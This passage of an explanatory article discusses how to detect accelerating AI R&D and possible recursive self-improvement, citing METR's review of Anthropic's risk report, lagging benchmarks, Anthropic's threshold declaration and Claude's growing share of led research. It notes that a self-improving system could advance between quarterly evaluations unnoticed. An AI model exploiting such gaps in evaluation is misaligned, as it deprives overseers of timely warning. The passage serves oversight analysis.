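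METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and relied partly on an overall score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's best overall estimate was also that the pace had about doubled, but Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this estimate applies to the kinds of task that are easy to measure. If slow, subjective skills improved less, broad progress was slower than the score suggests.

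The result also depends on which models someone counts. Zvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change in pace. Including unreleased models makes the acceleration much clearer. A persistent weakness is less of a problem when measuring a trend. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi argues for comparing Claude models with earlier Claude models, because the same relative weaknesses lower the scores of both. That works only while the capability profile keeps roughly the same shape, and a self-improving system's profile might change.

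Benchmarks also reveal faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) observes. In November 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 9, it said that Mythos 5.2 itself didn't appear to meet its AI research threshold. The next day, it declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already judged it plausible that models from July had met the threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

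An uneven self-improver would make the delay longer, because the average of its abilities might not rise much until it had built a successor with the missing ones. In the AI Futures Project's forecast, the step from a superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence takes about two months, so a company that tested its models every three months could miss it.

Measuring AI research directly should give an earlier warning. Anthropic tracks how much of its research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request under human oversight. Business Today reports that this share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Such a rise could happen without the system getting any better at chemistry. But it could also be partly due to staff becoming more willing to delegate, and separate tests would be needed to find out whether the same system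 has learned to hack or persuade.
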